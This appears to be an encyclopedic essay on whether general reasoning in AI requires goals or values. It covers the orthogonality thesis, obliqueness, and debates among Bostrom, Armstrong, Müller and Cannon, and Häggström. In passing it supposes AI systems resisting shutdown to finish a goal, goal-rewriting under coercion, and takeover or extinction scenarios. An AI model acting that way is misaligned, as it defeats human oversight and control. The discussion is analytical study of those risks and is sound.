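# Does general reasoning in AI systems require goals or values?

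## What could it mean to say that reasoning needs goals?

An open question in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind is whether a system can reason well about almost anything without goals or values of its own. Some researchers think it cannot, because a reasoner must choose which thoughts to pursue and needs some basis for choosing. Others think a system could understand things without wanting anything. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is part of the same debate. "Goal" has several meanings in this debate, so a person can accept that reasoning needs goals under one meaning and reject it under another.

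### Finding the way across town

A woman who has just moved to a town has to get from the railway station to her new flat. A friend could write her a list of turns to memorise: left out of the station, second right, then left at the petrol station. The list works without naming her destination because the friend chose the turns with it in mind. If one of the roads is closed, the list won't get her there.

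When someone types an address into a route planner, the destination becomes part of the procedure, in the sense that a different address would produce different turns. If a road is closed, the software finds another route to the same address. It stops when the user arrives or cancels, and it would work just as well for a user who planned to burgle the place.

The woman wants to be at home, and nobody had to set her that problem. If the phone dies, she will ask a stranger or find a taxi, and if the lock on the front door jams, she will deal with that too. Each of these cases therefore involves a goal, whether it is in the friend's head, in a setting that lasts as long as the journey, or in a want the woman had before the journey began.

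Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that wanting is an integral part of steering the world successfully. *The Road to Wanting* draws a similar contrast between a driver who memorises turns and one who learns the street map and plots her own paths. The second driver copes with new journeys much more quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she also needs something to score outcomes, and that behaviour looks more "wantlike" as such machinery accumulates. The driving example supports the part about maps and planning, but the dispute is over whether a component that scores outcomes amounts to wanting.

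Vafa and colleagues studied something close to this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained neural networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, given the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The street map they reconstructed from the networks' outputs bore little resemblance to the real one, and route-finding broke down when they forced detours, which suggested a memorised list. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), examined the internals of the most accurate network and found a faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. They traced the network's errors mostly to a faulty signal for the taxi's position, especially late in long rides that were still far from their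 destination.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate component, called a "goal compass", that encodes the direction of the destination and makes turns that lead that way more probable. When they removed it, the network still produced legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. When they fixed the compass at north or south, the taxi went in that direction. In this network, knowledge of the streets is therefore separable from direction towards an end. The compass is a goal in roughly the sense that the address in the phone is one, because it depends on the destination stated at the start of the ride, and a further feature marks arrival and ends the ride. Navigating a street grid is much narrower than general reasoning, so the result settles little about the larger question. It does show that training only on prediction can produce an internal component that researchers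 find natural to call a goal.

### Reasoning, goals and values

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of reasoning for language models. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) surveys existing definitions, most of which define it as thinking about something logically, and concludes that the meaning is "not clear at all". In philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, reasoning is commonly taken to start from some of a subject's attitudes, such as beliefs, and to end by forming or changing others. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. *What is Reasoning?* (McHugh and Way, 2018) uses it only for a person's conscious, active reasoning.

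Researchers who work with language models tend to define reasoning by behaviour instead. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists behaviours such as deriving conclusions, solving problems in several steps, applying an ability in new contexts and revising a conclusion when new evidence comes in. A behavioural definition suits this question better. If reasoning required consciousness, the answer for machines would depend first on whether they are conscious, and only then on goals. General reasoning therefore means drawing conclusions or finding solutions in many steps, on problems the system was not specifically built or trained to solve.

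Goals differ from beliefs in what ought to happen when they fail to match the world. Someone who finds that a belief is false has reason to drop it, whereas someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that she hasn't yet gone will go shopping rather than drop the intention. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to machines, with models of the world corresponding to beliefs and goals to desires. An AI system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, even if the same concepts are active in both.

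"Goal" can still mean two things. A task aim is the standard for success on the problem at hand, such as a valid proof or an accurate probability, and it ends when the problem is done. An outcome preference, or "goal" in the strong sense, is a lasting tendency to favour some states of the world over others and to choose outputs that bring about the favoured ones. The address in the phone is a task aim, while the woman's wish to be at home is an outcome preference. People also distinguish a final goal, which someone pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which is only a means, as finding a taxi is for her.

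It is hard to tell from the outside which goals a system has, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure is possible. One existing proposal is to measure how well a mouse's movements in a maze fit the hypothesis that it is doing its best to reach some cheese. They object that if there is no cheese, every path serves the supposed goal equally well, so aimless wandering looks the same as searching. Even with cheese in the maze, the mouse might want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and the same movements fit all of these. An experimenter could rule out some interpretations, but never all of them, by swapping the cheese for something else. The distinction between a task aim and an outcome preference is coarser and should often be easier to test, by checking whether the system keeps working towards anything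 after the task is finished.

The word "value" is even looser. A person's values are standing views about what is good or worth caring about, while in computer science a value may be just a number. A value-free reasoner is a system that reasons well and has no preferences about outcomes. Some writers use "value-free" more weakly, for a system without moral or human values. Under that usage, a system that aims only to win chess tournaments would be value-free.

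### How developers make a language model

Much of the evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a network of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set those weights in stages.

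The longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the piece that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, which here is prediction error. The trained model need not pursue that objective itself.

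Developers then refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples and by reward training. In reward training, the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect human judgements of which answers are better. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can supply the score, a method called training with verifiable rewards.

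Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written steps answers "a sugar cube" and gives a strained explanation for each line. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, drops the pencil and the candle because neither has much to do with height or drowning, and settles on the coffee bean. This is an example of evaluation of thoughts, which means rating candidate steps, ideas or plans during reasoning so that only some go forward. The first model may also have weighed candidates internally, but we can't tell from its answer.

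Goals can enter this process at several points. Developers turn models into agents by adding tools such as a web browser, and users then give the agents goals in ordinary language. Reward training may instil tendencies of its own. Even the base model has learned from text that people wrote to persuade, sell or entertain. In *The Scientist AI*, a design paper from the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hold that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. They grant, however, that text sampled from it often shows goal-seeking behaviour, because the people it imitates have goals.

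### Search and value functions

Evaluation is easier to see in older AI programs, because programmers wrote it by hand. David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain the basic method in *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. A search procedure starts with a description of the current situation, a set of permitted moves and a test that recognises a solution. It tries out sequences of moves in an internal representation until one passes the test. Direct optimisation solves each new problem by searching in this way, whereas amortised optimisation answers from a learned mapping without searching at the time.

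The textbook's example is route-finding. The best route might be the shortest, the quickest, or the one that best balances time, tolls and scenery. The program is given this criterion as a cost function, which assigns a number to each route. The preferences behind that number are the traveller's, and Poole and Mackworth note that travellers may be unable to articulate them. The program only has to find a route with a low number. To save time, it can choose which roads to examine first by using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the straight-line distance to the destination.

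In games, a value function does a similar job: it gives each position a number for how well things are likely to go from there. A program learning noughts and crosses might keep a table that holds, for every position, its current estimate of the chance of winning. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn ones get 0, and all others start at 0.5. The program mostly picks the move that leads to the highest number. After such a move it shifts the number for the earlier position a little towards the number for the later one:

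V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here V is the estimate and α is a small step size. With α at 0.1, a position rated 0.5 that leads to one rated 0.9 moves up to 0.54. If the opponent's play stays the same and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true chances of winning under best play. "Value" in this sense is a forecast with no moral content, and the method doesn't depend on which outcome is forecast. A programmer who wanted the program to lose could give the 1 to lost positions and change nothing else.

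### Five claims

"Reasoning needs goals" can mean any of the following, which run from weak to strong.

1. Some training objective or process of selection must have shaped the reasoner.
2. The reasoner must evaluate its thoughts while reasoning.
3. That evaluation must serve a task aim.
4. The system must have outcome preferences.
5. Those preferences must have a particular content, such as moral or human values.

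Claim 1 is about a system's history, and even the friend's list of turns has the right sort of history. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing this history with what happens inside the system. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wanted to beat Garry Kasparov for scientific fame and promotion. Deep Blue itself searched through chess moves, and it would be a mistake to infer that it wanted its engineers to become famous.

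Claims 2 and 3 concern what happens during reasoning. They differ because evaluation can happen without a problem to solve. A daydreamer, for example, lingers on pleasant thoughts and drops unpleasant ones. Claim 4 concerns the state of the world beyond the current problem, as well as the next problem. Claim 5 concerns what the system must want.

Some everyday comparisons from McHugh and Way help distinguish these claims. A knife is for cutting because someone designed it to cut, and a heart is for pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did. Both have a point in claim 1's sense. House-building is different because someone counts as intentionally building a house only if the aim of providing shelter guides the work. Checkmate is the point of chess by convention, but a person can play without trying to win. McHugh and Way think reasoning is like house-building, with getting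 things right as the aim, which is close to claim 3. They argue from how people consciously reason, so their argument applies to machines only to the extent that machines reason similarly.

### A thermostat, a calculator, a chess engine and a weather model

Familiar devices have some of the properties in these claims and lack others.

| Device | Shaped by training or selection (1) | Evaluates thoughts (2) | Evaluation serves a task aim (3) | Outcome preferences (4) | Moral or human values (5) |
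|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, by an engineer | No | No | In a thin sense | No |
| Calculator | Yes, by an engineer | No | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Weather model | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A simple thermostat is a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature and trips a switch. It makes no predictions and compares no options. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. Yet it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather, and they treat it as one of the simplest devices with wantlike behaviour. Chalmers agrees that a thermostat plausibly has a goal, in a sense that requires no mind. If they are right, then a thermostat has a minimal version of the property in claim 4 without the one in claim 2, so a system can have the property in a later claim without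 having those in all the earlier ones. Even so, claim 3 builds on claim 2, and claim 5 builds on claim 4.

A calculator has a clear standard of success, the correct sum, but that standard belongs to the people who designed it and use it. The calculator follows a fixed procedure and never chooses between candidate answers.

The chess engine is hard to classify. It rates positions by the prospect of winning the game, so it has the properties in claims 2 and 3. Fornasiere and colleagues also count it as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, all else being equal. But the preference covers positions on a board, and the engine does nothing to arrange a rematch or to stop its owner from switching it off. That might be because it has no preference about such things, or because it can only move pieces. Fornasiere and colleagues treat the range of actions open to a system as separate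 from its goals, and on their account an engine with a real outcome preference and no means of acting on it outside the game would look just like this one.

A conventional weather model calculates the future state of the atmosphere in steps of a few minutes. Forecasters judge it by its accuracy, but nothing in the running program ranks one line of calculation above another or favors one kind of weather. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a simulator based on the laws of nature as proof that prediction without preference is possible in principle, and it does prove that. But a weather model never has to choose which question to work on or which idea should get more computing time, and people who think reasoning needs goals usually think it needs them for these choices. None of the four devices is a general reasoner, so none is a counterexample to a claim about what general reasoning requires.

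Many disputes come from treating one claim as if it were another. Someone who concludes that a model wants reward because developers trained it on reward has moved from claim 1 to claim 4. Someone else argues that thinking means choosing between thoughts, that choosing means preferring, and that every thinker must therefore have preferences. This argument starts with preferences about thoughts and ends with preferences about the world. The reverse mistake is to infer that a general reasoner need not evaluate its own thoughts because a calculator wants nothing. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* explains that an agent programmed to pursue a fixed goal would not adapt to changing goals, and so would not be intelligent. This implies that intelligent agents have goals, but it need not support claim 4, because goals that an agent can swap as circumstances change may be only task aims.

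The answer matters because some people are trying to build a powerful AI without aims of its own. LawZero's planned system would estimate probabilities and check other AI systems' proposed actions for danger. Fornasiere and colleagues want it to be highly intelligent but have no preference about how the world turns out. Claims 1 to 3 could all be true without conflicting with this plan, since the system has a training objective, one part that proposes ideas and another that rates them, and accuracy as its standard. If claim 4 is true, the system would either reason poorly or have preferences its builders did not intend. Claim 5 would be better news if the values were moral, because any machine able to reason about everything would then already have some of the values people hope to give it.

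## Does the orthogonality thesis say that a reasoner can be free of values?

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason for doubting claim 5, that a general reasoner must have moral or human values. The thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and it doesn't imply that an agent can have no goals. It is therefore not a reason to doubt claim 4, though it is easily mistaken for one, because if no particular goal is required, it can seem that no goal is required at all.

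### Hume on reason and desire

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that our ends always come from our passions, and that reason works out how to achieve them. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he rejected the view, which he found among both philosophers and ordinary people, that reason and passion fight and that reason ought to win. An essay in the magazine Berfrois gives an everyday example of such a conflict, in which someone wants an unhealthy dessert but reasons that they shouldn't eat it. On Hume's account, another desire, such as the wish to stay healthy, holds the diner back. Reason only supplies the information that the dessert would get in the way.

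Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his own finger scratched is not going against reason. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia, extends this claim to machines, arguing that an agent with that preference could still form accurate models of the world and find good ways to get what it prefers. The article separates questions of fact from questions about what would be better. For example, someone can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether to go outside. But Hume's account explains what reason does for people, who already want things, so it leaves open what reason would do in a creature with no passions.

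### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so moving along one does not change your position along the other. In principle, he wrote, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

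Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This leaves out the ability to judge whether an end is worth pursuing. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to humanity relies on a broader notion of intelligence as well as this one. Prediction may not need an end, but planning and means-ends reasoning do, because a system can't be good at choosing means unless there is something for the means to achieve.

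The argument for the thesis is short. An agent considering a plan predicts what might follow from it. It scores each possible result, averages the scores according to how probable the results are, and picks the plan with the highest average:

score of a plan = Σ P(result | plan) × U(result)

Here P is the probability of a result if the plan goes ahead, U is the scoring rule, and Σ means adding up over all possible results. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of producing ten paperclips and a 30% chance of producing none. An agent that awards a point for each paperclip scores the plan at 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent that deducts a point for each paperclip scores it at −7 and looks for a different plan. Both agents agree on the 70%, and learning more about wire-bending machines would improve both their estimates. Since P doesn't depend on U, a programmer could replace a brilliant planner's scoring rule,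 and it would plan just as well for the new goal.

Arbital makes the same point with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them equally well. It also wouldn't need curiosity to do science, because it would study electromagnetism if that led to more paperclips.

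### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, considers the thesis trivially true of an agent with a scoring rule that programmers can swap. But he points out that neural networks, evolved programs and people don't have a clear, separate scoring rule, so the argument has to cover harder cases. He also concedes that the thesis is, strictly speaking, false. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. An agent also couldn't function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking what the goal was took twenty years.

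Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any other goal. For the harder cases, he appeals partly to the range of human motives, which runs from religious saints to serial killers. He argues that if a person has ever had a certain goal, people who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal.

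Armstrong claims only that such agents "can exist". He does not try to show that an agent would keep its goals as it became more intelligent, or that engineers would find every goal equally easy to instil. On Arbital, the thesis likewise means that at least one possible agent exists for each goal, though some designs can't hold some goals. Arbital also describes a strong form, in which the agent need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires.

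Even the claim about existence depends on how efficient the agent has to be. In comments on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called 99% confidence in it "clearly crazy" if the agent had to be as efficient as any other with the same resources. If 50% efficiency were enough, he would go as far as calling it "very likely". He also thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be an exception to the thesis, so its failure would not necessarily be good news for people.

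### Any goal, or no goal?

If Bostrom and Armstrong are right, claim 5 is false. One possible agent that can reason about anything but cares only about sand is enough to refute it. That agent doesn't refute claim 4, because it has a very strong outcome preference. Similarly, the route planner in the earlier example accepts any address but can't plan a route without one.

Armstrong defines an AI as something that can achieve goals in varied situations, and adds in a footnote, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." Informally, he counts an agent as having goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. His thesis doesn't cover systems without goals, so the existence of such a system would not contradict it.

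He does discuss something close to a value-free reasoner, which he calls an Oracle. This is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. He argues that anyone who could build an Oracle could attach it to a less capable AI with any goal they liked. That AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best served its goal. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to deny that Oracles are possible.

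The inference does not work in reverse. If agents with almost every goal are possible, one of them might have the final goal of answering questions accurately, and its answers might be as good as an Oracle's. But it would still have a goal, and it might resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it had finished. Armstrong's argument depends only on the Oracle's answers, so he does not need to settle whether an Oracle could work without goals.

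### Leaving the goal blank

It might seem that having no goal is just another setting of the scoring rule. The obvious way to try this is to give every result the same score, say 5. The probabilities of a plan's possible results add up to 1, so every plan then gets

Σ P(result | plan) × 5 = 5 × 1 = 5

If a planner gives every outcome a score of 5, a plan to cure a disease ties with a plan to spread it and with a plan to do nothing. The planner's choice then depends on whatever rule its programmer wrote for breaking ties. The planner also has no reason to gather information. Information normally helps a planner because it may reveal that a different plan would score higher, but here the best available plan scores 5 with or without it. Thinking for longer can't raise the score either, so a planner that used this score to decide when to think would have no reason to start.

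The indifferent planner predicts as well as an agent that wants to cure the disease, because the part that calculates P is the same in both. An outsider could still use that part to learn what each plan would lead to. If an engineer removed the scoring and the choosing and kept only that part, the result would be a predictor, like the weather model described earlier. A predictor has no place for a goal, not even an empty one. Both the indifferent planner and the predictor lack outcome preferences, but this makes only the planner worse at its job.

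To solve hard problems, the predictor has to choose what to think about. Arbital concedes that an efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions deserve computing power, and that this choice "seems to invoke some ordering". A paperclip maximiser can order questions by how much the answers would help it make more paperclips. A predictor would need another basis for its ordering, perhaps the task aim of answering the current question accurately. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show what that basis could be, because every agent it covers already has a final goal to guide such choices.

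### What is possible and what is likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim that strange goals are possible to the claim that they are probable. In a small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. These samples are far too small to show which reading is more common, but the name is easy to misunderstand because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

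Bostrom did not claim that goals and intelligence would be uncorrelated in the machines people build. He noted that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might not find it easy to give it a chosen goal. He also thought an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human values. This difference in difficulty makes some combinations of intelligence and goals more likely than others.

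### Do goals and knowledge come apart in practice?

A rival view, obliqueness, holds that goals tend to change as a mind becomes more intelligent, although different minds need not end up with the same ones. Its supporters point out that nobody could apply the planner's formula in full to a complicated world, because the calculation is too large. Real minds take shortcuts, and these may mix predicting with valuing. A mind must also define its goals in terms of its picture of the world, which it revises as it learns. A paperclip maximiser that came to describe everything in terms of fundamental physics would have to decide which arrangements of matter still counted as paperclips, and it might choose ones that its makers would not recognise.

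Another argument for obliqueness is that a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values, leaving behaviour the same. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one-in-three chance of rain, and minds getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. If carrying it for nothing counts as 1 unit of annoyance, leaving it at home gives her 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 units on average, and taking it gives her 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. Ben thinks the chance of rain is one in two, but minds getting wet only twice as much as carrying the umbrella for nothing. Leaving it gives him 1 unit on average, and taking it gives him 1/2. For both of them, leaving the umbrella is twice as bad as taking it, so both take it. If they heard the same forecast and revised their odds correctly, they would still choose alike. An observer couldn't tell from their choices which of them thought rain was more likely and which minded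 getting wet more. Supporters of obliqueness infer that if becoming more intelligent changes beliefs, we shouldn't expect it to leave values unchanged.

The umbrella case shows that behaviour reveals little about what is inside a mind, but it doesn't show that probabilities and preferences are mixed together there. A programmer could still store them separately, and anyone could ask Ben for the chance of rain and compare his answers with the weather. The argument about changing concepts is better because it describes something that happens to people. It gives a reason to expect a maturing AI's goals to drift, which counts against Arbital's strong form. An agent that has found a workable definition of a paperclip and sticks to it still seems possible, and the weak form requires only that possibility.

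The video game Minecraft provides a more practical objection. Beating the game takes a long series of steps, and an agent that gets a reward only for beating it generally fails to learn how. An agent that is also rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to beat the game, even though its reward differs from what its developers want. Critics conclude that goals and ability are not independent in systems that learn from reward, because some rewards produce more capable agents than others. They suspect that the same is true of nearly every way of building a mind. They also suspect that this is why evolution gave people a taste for useful things rather than a direct desire to leave descendants.

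This is good evidence about which agents are easy to train. But Arbital's version of the thesis allows for designs that favour some goals, and someone could use the extra rewards to teach an agent the game and then continue training with a reward for winning alone. The example also concerns the training objective, and an agent's success at the game doesn't show whether rewards for exploring made it care about exploring for its own sake. Both agents had a reward to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how well a system with no outcome preferences would reason.

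*Orthogonality is expensive* describes a trade-off in how fully a system separates its goals from its intelligence. An all-purpose system with full separation would need a prohibitive amount of computation, so most systems will separate the two only partly. This fits the difference between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser searches afresh each time, so changing its goal can mean changing one line of code. An amortised optimiser relies on learned answers and has to learn new ones when its goal changes.

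*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) goes further and rejects the separation for language models altogether. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals because both served survival. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it is both predicting that the berry may be poisonous and rejecting it. Values also make thinking manageable by picking out what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A mind that tried to model everything neutrally before deciding what mattered would never finish.

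Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they absorbed human values along with human knowledge from the text they learned to predict. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would propose human flesh as a raw material. That claim is too strong, because a model that has learned from horror stories can write one. Heylighen himself wants guardrails to stop models from explaining how to make a bomb, and developers would not need these guardrails if the knowledge always brought acceptable values with it.

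His argument about relevance is more persuasive, but a filter for relevance can serve many ends. A chess engine estimates how good each position is instead of examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and those estimates serve the aim of winning. The noughts-and-crosses program described earlier could learn equally useful estimates for losing. It would have to learn them from scratch, though, and a model that learned what is relevant from a vast amount of human writing could need a great deal of training to do the same. Heylighen has given a reason to expect that AI trained on human text will often reason along human lines, but he hasn't shown that a capable reasoner with other values is impossible.

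He also doesn't think today's language models want anything. He defines a value as any systematic preference between options, so a tendency to rate one next word as more plausible than another counts. He argues that goals come from the user's prompt and that the model has no drive of its own to preserve itself or gain power. He is defending claim 2, that a reasoner must evaluate its thoughts, but denying that language models have the outcome preferences in claim 4. If he is right about both, removing every kind of valuing from a language model would ruin its reasoning, but the model could already be a reasoner without values in claim 4's sense.

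## Would a general reasoner also judge its own goals?

People sometimes give up a goal after thinking hard about it. A banker may conclude that he has more money than he needs and retrain as a nurse. A machine that could reason about anything could presumably reason about its own goals, so one with the goal of filling the world with paperclips might conclude that this wasn't worth doing. If such reasoning would lead every general reasoner to sensible goals, that would be a new argument for claim 5, that a general reasoner must have moral or human values.

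### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise this possibility as an objection to a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. Its second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which allows such an AI to have almost any goal, including one that leads to human extinction.

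Müller and Cannon think the premise about control and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control requires general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities taken further. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, an argument that combines the two premises fails because its key word changes meaning.

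Müller and Cannon then consider reading both premises as claims about general intelligence. On that reading, something has to explain why the AI would keep a foolish goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them and go on acting as before. People sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act on the new one, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect a more intelligent mind to fail at any of these stages. On this view, a system that could never question a foolish goal would not be generally intelligent.

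Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would be a threat if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program searches for good moves and has no information about the rest of the world. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may accept losing a battle to win the war. They find it arbitrary to assume that a machine that can think like the general would never question whether winning matters.

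The comparison supports less than they need. The general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has changed only her means. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, but that adult presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before sitting down. Both examples show people noticing more of what bears on their goals, but not reasoning their way to a final goal that had no support in what they already cared about.

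Another risk is settling the question by definition. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion that Müller and Cannon started, a commenter offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical description of an extremely capable agent that would need too much computation to build. It pursues whatever reward its designers specify and never changes that reward. Another commenter replied that AIXI doesn't count, because it can't reason about its goals. If being "generally intelligent" requires the ability to question one's goals, then AIXI isn't generally intelligent, but a machine like it could still outperform people in physics, finance and war.

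### The paperclip maximiser thinks again

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and considers switching to preserving ecosystems. While it is deciding, it still wants paperclips, so it will choose whichever goal would lead to more of them. That will usually be its present goal.

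Häggström also describes a case in which the AI does change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its goal from its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation instead. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser concludes that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. It has reflected on its final goal and abandoned it, but every step of its reasoning served that goal.

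Häggström concludes that all intelligence may be instrumental, since he would struggle to name any part of it that doesn't serve "one goal or another". Müller and Cannon offer moral thinking as a counterexample. They object that, under the usual theory, an AI that plays the board game Go can think that killing everyone would help it win, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a clever Go player would know that keeping a promise for its own sake isn't better.

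Most people don't use "better" to mean better for the AI's goal, so Häggström tries a definition that doesn't depend on that goal, under which an action is bad if it reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The Go player could correctly conclude that killing everyone would be bad in this sense and go ahead anyway, because Go is its only goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI which switched goals for that reason had never been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The same answer could explain away any change of goal, including the banker's, so no observed change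 could count against the view that reasoning always serves a goal already held.

"One goal or another" also covers both task aims and outcome preferences. To work out whether killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure, the Go player needs the task aim of getting the answer right. Its preference for winning at Go might explain why it asked the question, but the calculation would be the same for a system that received the question from someone else. Häggström's scenarios show how an agent with an outcome preference would judge its goals, but not that a system needs such a preference to judge goals at all.

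### Finding moral truths by reasoning

Häggström's argument would be in doubt if an AI could discover that some goals are better than others. Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Some of them argue that a mind able to find mathematical truths would find moral truths too. People learn about prime numbers by reasoning, even though nobody can see or touch one, and an AI able to take over the world would surely know more mathematics than people do. These realists would find it odd if such an AI couldn't also reason about ethics. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues more cautiously that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AI will agree on values, and an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow those values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

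The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel as bad as it would on any other day. He seems irrational. Some realists infer that a more rational mind would drop this quirk, and an obsession with paperclips for the same reason.

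But the man has all the facts, and his preferences needn't contradict each other. He is irrational only if rationality includes wanting the right things, and the dispute is about whether superior intelligence brings that kind of rationality. A realist can say that he is making a mistake and that a genius could keep making it.

Another problem with the comparison to mathematics is that mathematicians can check each other's proofs, while opposed moral outlooks may each be consistent. A commenter in the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Neither would need to switch sides, because their loyalties came from history rather than logic.

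Häggström says the realist needs three things to be true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if it were true. Even then, people might not be safe, because if pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral AI might turn human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

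### Understanding, believing and being moved

The realist's argument treats three separate abilities as one. Someone understands a moral claim if they know what it means and what would follow from it. They believe it if they also think it is true. They are moved by it if they have some motivation to act on it. An anthropologist can understand a taboo without believing in it, and a man can believe that he ought to visit a sick friend without feeling any motivation to go.

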